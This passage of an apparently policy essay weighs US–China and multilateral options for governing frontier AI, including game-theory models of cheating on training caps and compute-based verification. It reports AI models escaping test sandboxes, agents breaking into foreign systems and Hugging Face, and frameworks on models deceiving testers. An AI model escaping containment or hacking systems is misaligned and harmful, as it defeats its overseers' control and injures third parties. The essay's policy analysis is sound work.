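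The usual reply is that China already regulates AI at home. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of short essays by specialists, notes that the Chinese government has issued dozens of regulatory documents on AI, some binding and some not, while the United States has relied mainly on existing law. Poe Zhao wrote in The Indian Express that a company offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China may first have to pass a security assessment and register. After launch, it must police content, protect users and label AI output.

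These rules show that Beijing can make its companies obey, which is valuable in a partner, but they are weaker evidence that it fears losing control of AI. Much of China's internet regulation controls information, both for political repression and to address real social harms.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, is better evidence of concern. It covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and China's binding rules apply to services for the public. A Chinese company could probably run a dangerous model internally for months without triggering most of them. The American models that broke into other systems in July were also internal, so this gap includes the kind of incident that most alarmed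 Washington.

The Chinese Communist Party also has a selfish reason to care about AI safety, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its hold on power. The Center for American Progress thinks the party worries less about its own companies than about an American one releasing a model too early under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing would want to know a great deal about the safety of American AI but might still do little to make Chinese AI safer.

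An easy way to test Fedasiuk's view would be to seek an agreement that requires no trust. An essay in the ChinaFile collection suggests that the two countries screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that a terrorist could not simply buy the sequence of a dangerous virus. Both countries would benefit, and an American buyer could check whether Chinese suppliers were complying by placing a suspicious order. If China refused even this, Fedasiuk's view would look considerably stronger.

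Talks may be useful even if the other side is insincere. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that a country that cut itself off would lose the chance to understand and exploit its rival's vulnerabilities. This is a good answer to American sceptics, but it would make Chinese sceptics less willing to talk.

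### Rules written by the stronger side

Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner. One reason is what China calls the "unequal treaties", which it had to sign after military defeats in the nineteenth century. They opened its ports to foreign trade, gave up territory including Hong Kong and exempted many foreigners from Chinese courts. Chinese officials are wary of a new agreement that could slow their country's development or lock it into second place.

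Whether a cap on training would do this depends on where the two governments set it. A cap at the size of the largest American training run to date would favour China, because its companies could still catch up while American ones could not train on a larger scale. A much lower cap, such as the 10^24 operations in the draft treaty, could do what the strategists fear. Owners could keep running models they had already trained above the limit, but a country with fewer of those models would not be allowed to train more. Both countries would face the same limit, but the United States would start with better models. Chinese experts also tend to think of AI as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons, so a cap seems to them to give up a lot of growth for an uncertain benefit.

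Some in China also suspect that American companies raise safety fears to keep control of the technology, and that requests for safety data are a way to steal secrets. American officials have done much to encourage these suspicions. Bessent told Congress that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", and Trump says that whoever wins AI wins everything. According to ChinaFile, Chinese officials asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model and did not get it. Anthropic had a sound reason to keep a powerful hacking tool away from a rival government, but the situation is uncomfortable for Beijing, because an American company has a model that might find holes in Chinese networks while American officials want China to restrict its own models.

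Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, gave the bluntest version in a speech in Malaysia. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said, according to NDTV Profit, and he named China's control of rare earths as a means of preventing it. Gao was not speaking for the government, but his argument closely resembles Bessent's, since each thinks his own country's strength is the safeguard against the other's.

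The China Central Television post about terms for talks also called on Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies equally. It called for the United States to start by investigating companies such as Anthropic and putting them through outside audits. The Center for American Progress replies that this has mostly happened. Several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The federal licensing system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American models currently face tighter controls in the United States than Chinese ones do. Taking Anthropic's best products off the market would be an odd first step in a plan to contain China.

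That is persuasive about American motives in 2026, but it does not resolve China's worry about the future. The licensing system is secret, so Beijing cannot confirm how it works, and a later administration could use it against Chinese models without breaking any promise. Publishing the rules would do Washington little harm and would address that worry better than further assurances.

Chinese objections are thus mainly to American control of the rules, and Beijing does not share Washington's dislike of international regulators. At the same Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, called for better regulation and closer international cooperation. Beijing has pressed for a UN body on AI since soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The United States would find it harder to write the rules alone in a body with many members, which is a large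 part of why China wants one and Washington objects.

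## The case for a body open to more countries

China's reasons for wanting a body with many members are partly selfish, but the argument for one does not depend on them. Roughly four in five people live outside the United States and China. They have a stake in the rules if an AI model could help start an epidemic or shut down a foreign power grid, but a two-country body would give them no say.

### Rules for people who did not write them

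Görgen (2026), an adviser at Brazil's development ministry, makes the complaint from that country's point of view in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Görgen expects poorer countries to supply data, energy and minerals and to lose jobs to AI agents, while a few companies in two countries collect most of the gains. If the United States and its allies design the new institutions alone, Görgen argues, those institutions will serve club members and "leave everyone else managing the consequences". Adding China to the club would not change much for Brazil.

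Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations) that rules will be legitimate only if middle powers and developing countries help write them. Palacio proposes that governments make commitments and update them regularly, as they do on climate change, and would add independent testing and penalties for governments that ignore their promises.

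The strength of this objection depends on whom the rules restrict. If Washington and Beijing limited only their own companies, other countries would have little to complain about. Most countries had no vote on American–Soviet missile limits either, but welcomed them. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would normally stop chip sales to countries that stayed out, and a government that lost its chip supply under a treaty written by two others would have a real grievance.

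A joint body could also protect its founders' lead. Chinese strategists fear that a cap on training would lock their country into second place, and a French or South Korean company would have the same reason to fear a cap that Washington and Beijing set together.

Finally, a dangerous model may come from outside the United States and China. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The remaining 10%, two-thirds of China's share, is spread over many countries. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed to train an equally capable model to a third each year, a developer with a ninth of an American company's computing power could match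 that company's current model in about two years. South Korea already has a law that singles out systems trained with around 10^26 operations, and the Emirati company G42 has published its own framework for frontier risks (GCSP, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, 2026).

AI accidents already affect other countries. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health data portal, and an AI agent tried and failed to hack the website of Canada's national library, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn*. Neither country would have received a warning through the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. As American allies, Australia and Canada could expect Washington to warn them anyway, but Kenya or Peru might hear nothing.

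### What the United Nations has

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies through resolution 79/325, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel warned in its first report, in July 2026, that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of AI's dangers is clear. The chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the panel more credible, but it leaves the difficult policy choices to governments.

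Governments are supposed to discuss those choices in the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to give top priority to "capacity-building", meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A watchdog open to every government would therefore face constant pressure to spend its time on access to AI. Poorer countries reasonably want that access, but providing it is a different job from checking laboratories.

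Neither body can give companies orders, or test or inspect their models. The panel has a three-year term, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. At an expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant thought the UN would do best by coordinating existing institutions.

Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, calling on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The Dialogue has only one session scheduled before the deadline, in May. Governments would also have to create the oversight themselves, and Washington has already told the UN that it rejects global governance of AI.

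France has tried a smaller group with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Having companies sign alongside governments is useful because it let OpenAI and Anthropic accept commitments that American law does not yet require. But the promise of testing commits them to little, because each company decides for itself when testing is appropriate.

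### The organisation in Shanghai

China has founded its own permanent organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent body, headquartered in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance.

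By mid-August it had 38 founders, according to Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist on the BRICS group of emerging economies, in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. No G7 or EU country has joined, and neither has India, which also wants to speak for developing countries.

WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Each state has one vote. According to the legal scholar Magliveras (2026), two-thirds of the members must attend for a decision to be valid, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could carry a vote. On paper, China could therefore lose a vote in the organisation it founded and hosts, whereas it would have a veto in a two-country body.

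But the members will vote on little that concerns frontier safety. WAICO's three priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The agreement covers only civilian AI, leaves disputes to consultation without compulsory arbitration, and creates no permanent scientific body, although WAICO intends to help align technical standards.

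The organisation's money will come from annual dues, income from joint projects and, if the Council approves, donations from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik points out that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of gifts. A Chinese AI company could therefore fund much of an organisation that helps shape the standards for the company's products.

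Some experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was mostly for show. That seems a little harsh, since Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 countries a weather-warning system that could save lives. This is development aid, though, and much of it would be worth having even if nobody worried about frontier models.

The organisation is still getting started. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that in November China became the first founder to approve the agreement. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Members held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran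 proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

WAICO could still become one side's bloc even though it is open to every state. The United States leads a partnership called Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Sytnik writes that American officials have drafted a warning that countries also joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both, so it may be the first country to find out whether the United States will act on the warning.

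### A public record of escapes

The most specific request for an open body came in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published on 13 October. About 400 scientists signed it, and the number had risen to nearly 500 by 24 October, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026). The signatories include Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and at least one professor at a Chinese university, Haixin Duan of Tsinghua.

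The letter followed the break-ins of the summer, in which AI models got out of sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them. The scientists who signed it want developers to start by "airgapping" any model that is good at hacking, which means disconnecting it from the internet. Airgapping is safe but limits what researchers can learn about a model that people will use online. The scientists therefore want an international body to set standards for giving a model more access without letting it escape. Developers would also have to report containment failures to the body, which would keep a record of them, and the reports would eventually become public.

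The body would do much less than an inspectorate. The scientists do not ask for it to license models, enter data centres or slow anyone down, so governments would have few secrets to protect from it. Publication is the best part of the proposal. A notice sent through a US–China channel would reach only two governments, but an engineer in Paris or Seoul could read a public record and check whether the same trick worked on their own sandbox. Delaying publication would give developers time to fix the weakness.

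The scientists are less clear about who would make companies report. An international body cannot fine OpenAI or Tencent unless a government gives it that power, so the record would depend on the same domestic reporting laws as the incident channel. In September six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House, which have no formal means of enforcement, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks Europe's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI.

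Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He blames the incidents mainly on bad engineering and does not see them as signs of an existential risk. But someone with that view still has a good reason to support this body, since it would mostly share lessons about bad engineering.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to G7 counterparts about a related idea, a "technology stability board" to evaluate models. China is not in the G7, so a board limited to that group would not cover Chinese models unless their developers chose to submit them.

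### Slow bodies and absent powers

Large groups of countries often take years to agree on binding rules. Members of the World Health Organization took nearly a decade to reach consensus on their tobacco convention, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025). They needed more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, even though COVID-19 had just killed millions of people. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has three years to draft only the elements of an agreement. It works by consensus, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, so a single government can hold up the rest.

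WAICO went from a speech to a signed agreement in only a year, which shows that many countries can also move quickly. But its members promised very little, and the American and Chinese commitments of September 2026 came quickly for much the same reason. Speed probably depends more on how much governments have to give up than on how many take part, but when the rules are demanding, each extra member is one more that might refuse.

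The second problem is that the two countries with most of the computing power may stay away. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on military AI, and 35 signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* in The Straits Times. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer text at the two previous summits. Some may have declined to sign this time because the principles were more concrete, although tension between Washington and its European allies also played a part.

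Even if the United States and China did not join, an open body could set standards and publish a record of incidents, but it could not stop a training run in either country. Trager thinks foreign customers would make some companies follow the body's rules.

### Two founders first, others later

The middle course is for the United States and China to agree first and let others join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and barred everyone else from acquiring them. Other governments then bargained for changes, including a promise to negotiate on disarmament and a conference every five years to review the treaty. Countries began signing in 1968, and almost every state eventually joined. But China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed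 out until 1992, and India never joined and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

Two rivals could quickly write a text that most of the world would accept, partly because other countries had time to change it before it was final. The countries most likely to refuse were large ones that resented the founders' privileges. With AI, India would again be an obvious candidate to refuse.

The founders would also have to decide how much power to give up. Another draft treaty appears on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its *Article III* gives each council member one vote, takes geography into account when filling seats, and lets a simple majority approve a challenge inspection. Washington and Beijing would probably dislike it because neither could block an inspection alone.

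Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists other possibilities, such as permanent seats or votes weighted by size. Weighting votes by computing power would give the United States about three-quarters of them, so China would not agree. A more promising compromise would require both founders' consent for any new limit on training, but let a majority that excludes the accused country decide on inspections. Each founder could then block a tighter cap on its own training, but could not veto an inspection to hide a breach of the rules it had accepted.

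A watchdog that promises to admit other countries later may never do so. The UN has grown from 51 members to 193, but the five permanent members of its Security Council still have the vetoes they gave themselves in 1945. For other countries to take the promise seriously, the founding document should specify when they may join and what they have to do first.

GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, points out that rules for aviation and nuclear safety began with narrow, practical steps and later widened. For AI, the easiest step would be to share incident notices. Whenever an American or Chinese AI agent broke into a system in a third country, the two governments could send that country the same notice they send each other. This would take them very little extra effort and would not require giving any other country a vote.

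## Would either country gain by cheating?

Washington and Beijing would give up almost nothing by sending a notice to a third country, so neither has much reason to break a promise to send one. But a country that secretly ignored a limit on training might pull ahead. Opponents of such limits usually assume that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Scher and colleagues, who call the incentive to cheat illusory, think a country does better by racing only if it expects its rival to race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard example of each situation.

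### When racing always pays

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training. The values below are made up, and higher numbers are better. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend more and run a greater risk of disaster. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
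| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspectors can change the result. If they catch a cheat in time, the other country starts racing too, and each gets 1. If the probability of this is p, cheating gives p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4, or 4 − 3p, on average. Restraint gives 3, so it is at least as good once p reaches 1/3. Cheating can therefore be worse than restraint on average even if inspectors miss most secret programmes.

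The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends heavily on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 10, perhaps because the winner could dominate its rival for good, cheating would be worth 10 − 9p, where p is the chance of being caught. Inspectors would then have to catch cheating at least 7/9 of the time, or about 78%.

### When racing pays only out of fear

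Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a rushed AI system might escape its developer's control and endanger the winner along with everyone else. The other values stay the same. The United States then does better by restraining if China restrains, since 3 is more than 2, but it still does better by racing if China races.

Let q be the probability that China will restrain itself, as the United States sees it. For the United States, restraint is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is therefore the better choice if q is more than 1/2. Neither country wants to cheat, but each may race for fear that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

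Specialists disagree about which game-theory model fits the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that a country's security depends on how far ahead of its rival it is, and that strategic defeat is a more immediate danger than losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the main reason for racing is also a reason not to, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could start a war or end with nobody in control.

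*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be before racing alone is no better than a joint pause, which ends the prisoner's dilemma. It counts a joint pause as neither a gain nor a loss. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough, because a lone racer's expected gain is then zero: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If a disaster would be 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. A leader who thought AI would soon cure major diseases, and that many people would therefore die because of a delay, would need a higher chance of disaster before preferring to pause.

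### What a watchdog changes

If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a watchdog has to ensure that neither gains by cheating. It must find a secret programme early enough for the other country to respond, and that country must be willing to do so. Talks between officials would help little, because each country would want to cheat even if it were sure the other was honest.

In the stag hunt, a watchdog only has to reassure each country that the other will keep its promise. Sheehan's technical talks could provide some of that reassurance without inspectors. Inspections would still help, even if they were not very good. If inspectors caught half of all cheats in time, a country that kept its promise would be less likely to end up with nothing. Each country would then need to be only 25% confident that the other would keep its promise, down from 50%.

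Inspectors' mistakes make cooperation harder to sustain in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, if inspectors wrongly accused an honest country one time in ten, and the accusation set off a race, they would need to catch 40% of real cheats instead of a third to deter cheating. If they wrongly accused it one time in four, they would need to catch half.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the prisoner's dilemma to a case where monitoring costs money. With payoffs similar to those in the table, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a calculating rival. But a reckless one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government worried about that kind of rival would want a much higher chance of detection.

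Gan also found that an agreement can become harder to keep over time. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind it both pause for three years while their data centres keep growing. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it cheated after two years, with far more chips available, it would need less than six. The leader has less time to respond as the pause goes on, so monitoring has to become faster and more expensive. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

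The dates depend on assumed values, so 19 months is not a forecast. The direction seems right, though, so an agreement should probably limit new data centres as well as training, as the electricity cap described earlier would. Delays would also shorten an agreement. In Gan's example, it would last only about 11 months if the leader needed two months to restart its programme, or if a joint council spent two months arguing over an inspector's report.

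### Unequal countries and disobedient companies

The table gives both countries the same payoffs, but their real payoffs would differ. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get half of the control over the future if both raced. If the leading country expected 60% instead, the agreement would last about three months. The weaker country would gain less from the agreement and more from a secret breakout.

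Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examined unequal countries in more detail. In their model, a country that races towards superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it. They found four possible situations, depending on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains and how bad a loss of control would be:

- Both countries pause, because the danger outweighs any prize.
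- Both race.
- Both would like to pause, but each will do so only if it trusts the other.
- The leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it.

Under their formulas, whether both countries will pause depends on how far ahead one of them is. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched countries that can predict its outcome fairly well, a joint pause holds if each thinks a loss of control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If one country instead has a 90% chance of winning, it will pause, even while its rival races, once it thinks a loss of control would be about as bad as winning would be good. The country behind will join the pause only if it thinks a loss of control would be about 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good, because it has much less to lose by racing. So if China is well behind, Chinese leaders would have to be considerably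 more worried about a loss of control than American leaders before a pause suited both.

All of these models treat a country as a single person making one decision. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections, which reward short-term decisions, and that a country which loses the race might go on to build its own superintelligence anyway. An American or Chinese company could also break a training limit without telling its government, and AI agents could break one without telling the company. In the models, the other country responds to any breach by racing, which would be a very bad way to handle an accident. A real agreement would need milder responses, such as suspending the company responsible.

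### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put Chinese models between six months and a year behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average gap of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI, and adds two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

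The gap would probably be larger if Chinese companies could not learn from American models. ChinaTalk reports that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. They can also copy published ideas and buy training data for less than American companies paid a few months earlier.

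If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait another six months to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could therefore slow down alone and probably lose only part of its lead. In the stag hunt, if restraining alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the United States would need only a one-in-three expectation of Chinese restraint to justify its own.

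But American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90–99%. If those defences last, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown will do less to slow China, because Chinese progress will depend less on American progress.

### Whether a short lead would be decisive

A lead of six months to a year could be worth a great deal or very little. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the stability of an agreement depends on how much cheating raises a country's chance of winning. If a few months' head start were enough to win, verification alone would not keep the agreement stable, because the cheating country could win before anyone responded.

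Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that neither country can win because military and economic competition in AI has no finish line. Leads are also short-lived. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. The United States could make a lead permanent only by conquering China or destroying its ability to do AI research. Either attempt could end in nuclear war, because many of China's nuclear weapons are not on networks that an AI could easily attack.

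They acknowledge that recursive self-improvement could be an exception, quickly turning a small lead into a large one. In May they doubted this would happen, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and AI still needs chips and electricity. By September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That weakens their case for a lasting balance, although it does not show that the leader would keep the gains to itself.

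In Gan's example, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpassed human experts in every field, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader kept its promise for the full three years. The follower would overtake the paused leader for a while, but would then progress slowly because it had nobody to copy. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

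This seems roughly right for current AI. With superintelligence, both the prize and the danger could be far larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a country with such a system might come to dominate all others, but that the system might dominate everyone if it escaped control. Racing alone to superintelligence might therefore be worth 10, but it might also be worth less than 2.

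### How much each government fears losing control

The two countries are in a stag hunt only if their leaders fear AI, because governments act on the dangers they believe in. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the median AI researcher in a large survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10%. A leader who accepted those figures would be in a stag hunt if they thought such a disaster 9 to 19 times as bad as winning would be good, which does not seem an extreme view of human extinction.

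There is little sign that either president thinks this way. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" after the heads of the leading American companies called for a slowdown in September, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He and Bessent have both described AI as a winner-takes-all race, the belief least compatible with a joint pause.

Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that governments have become steadily more worried since 2023. They cite Biden's executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. Their evidence is out of date for the United States, because Trump cancelled Biden's order soon after returning to office. The break-ins of 2026 are probably better evidence, and they led to a dialogue and an incident channel but did not lead Washington to slow down.

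The signs from Beijing are mixed. Xi has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, and China's voluntary safety framework covers models that deceive their testers. But Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing called Amodei's plan for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times said the plan was meant to preserve American dominance.

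### Amodei's ranking of possible agreements

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He ranked four possible agreements with countries such as China, from easiest to hardest, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*:

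1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Common tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. A substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or a pause.

How much a country could gain by cheating depends on the rule. Neither government gains much by letting terrorists use its AI to make a disease, so a ban on that would need little policing. Skipping a test might save a company a few weeks. A country that secretly ignored a pause or a speed limit on AI development could gain much more, so inspectors would need a better chance of catching it.

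Amodei argues that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" while possibly making it much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other. He would probably be right if both countries slowed by the same amount, because the American lead would change little.

It is less clear that the United States could do this alone. When Gan modelled a leader that waited before using each new model for AI research, the leader's own risk of catastrophe fell but the world's rose, because the follower kept racing and could catch up at a dangerous stage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress in November to require a similar wait, of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to build the next. Over six generations of models, these waits would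 add up to 12 to 18 months, at least as long as the whole American lead by his estimate. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep using older models while they waited, and Chinese companies would have less to copy. But the delay would still be more than a small disadvantage if China didn't slow down too.

### Amodei's change of mind and his critics

Amodei was much more pessimistic in January, when he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on because nobody could enforce a deal. In effect, he was describing a prisoner's dilemma with no inspectors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he preferred to deny China advanced chips while it was "several years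 behind" in making them.

By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted mandatory testing and a government able to block dangerous models, with stricter measures perhaps to follow. In September he argued for going further because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still opposes a pause, and he thought one in 2023 would have wasted time because earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about safety. His reasons explain why slowing down has become more valuable, but not how anyone would enforce a deal with China, a question he raised himself in January.

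The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised the January essay for committing to the race because others would go ahead regardless, and for treating China too much as an enemy. This is a serious objection if the race is a stag hunt. If the head of a leading American company says that China will never stop, Beijing has a reason to expect that America won't either. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that when a government invests in winning a race, the other side sees this as proof that there is one.

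Critics of Amodei's later essays disagree about whether he goes too far or not far enough. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" at present. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI companies to stop altogether and ridicules Anthropic's voluntary version of the waiting period, which lasts only 14 days. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself and argues that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for evaluators, are effective only because governments can punish banks.

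The New Indian Express criticizes Amodei for wanting to slow American AI down while widening the American lead with chip controls. Under that plan, the leader holds back while the country behind races, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues a wider lead makes the country behind less willing to stop. Gan's results partly support Amodei, because a bigger lead gives the United States more time to respond to cheating. Chip controls may therefore make an agreement safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing.

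The newspaper also points out that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training the next AI model looks from outside much like one answering users' questions. If inspectors could not tell them apart, p would be close to zero. A speed limit would then work only if both governments were already too frightened to cheat.

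## Can data centres and training runs be monitored?

A joint body would not have to judge a data centre from the outside. It could count chips, read electricity meters, attach instruments to cables and repeat parts of a computation to see whether the result matched. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, divide the work into four questions:

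1. Did a declared computation really produce the model that its owner says it produced?
2. Do the model, its data and its code have the properties that the rules require?
3. Do the declared computations account for everything that the known data centres did?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or many scattered chips working together?

A country could report honestly on every declared site and still cheat at a secret one. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips as well as learn what they are being used for, and both are easier when a training run is large.

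### How big a training run is

This example uses a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but the example assumes 35% of that speed because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data.

One chip then does 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 operations a day, or about 3 × 10^19. The run takes 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^19), or about 3.3 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 33,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 46 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost about $1 billion.

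A developer would struggle to buy, power and staff a data centre of this size in secret, but could make it less conspicuous by training more slowly. Using 11,000 chips for 300 days would draw only 15 megawatts.

### Finding the chips

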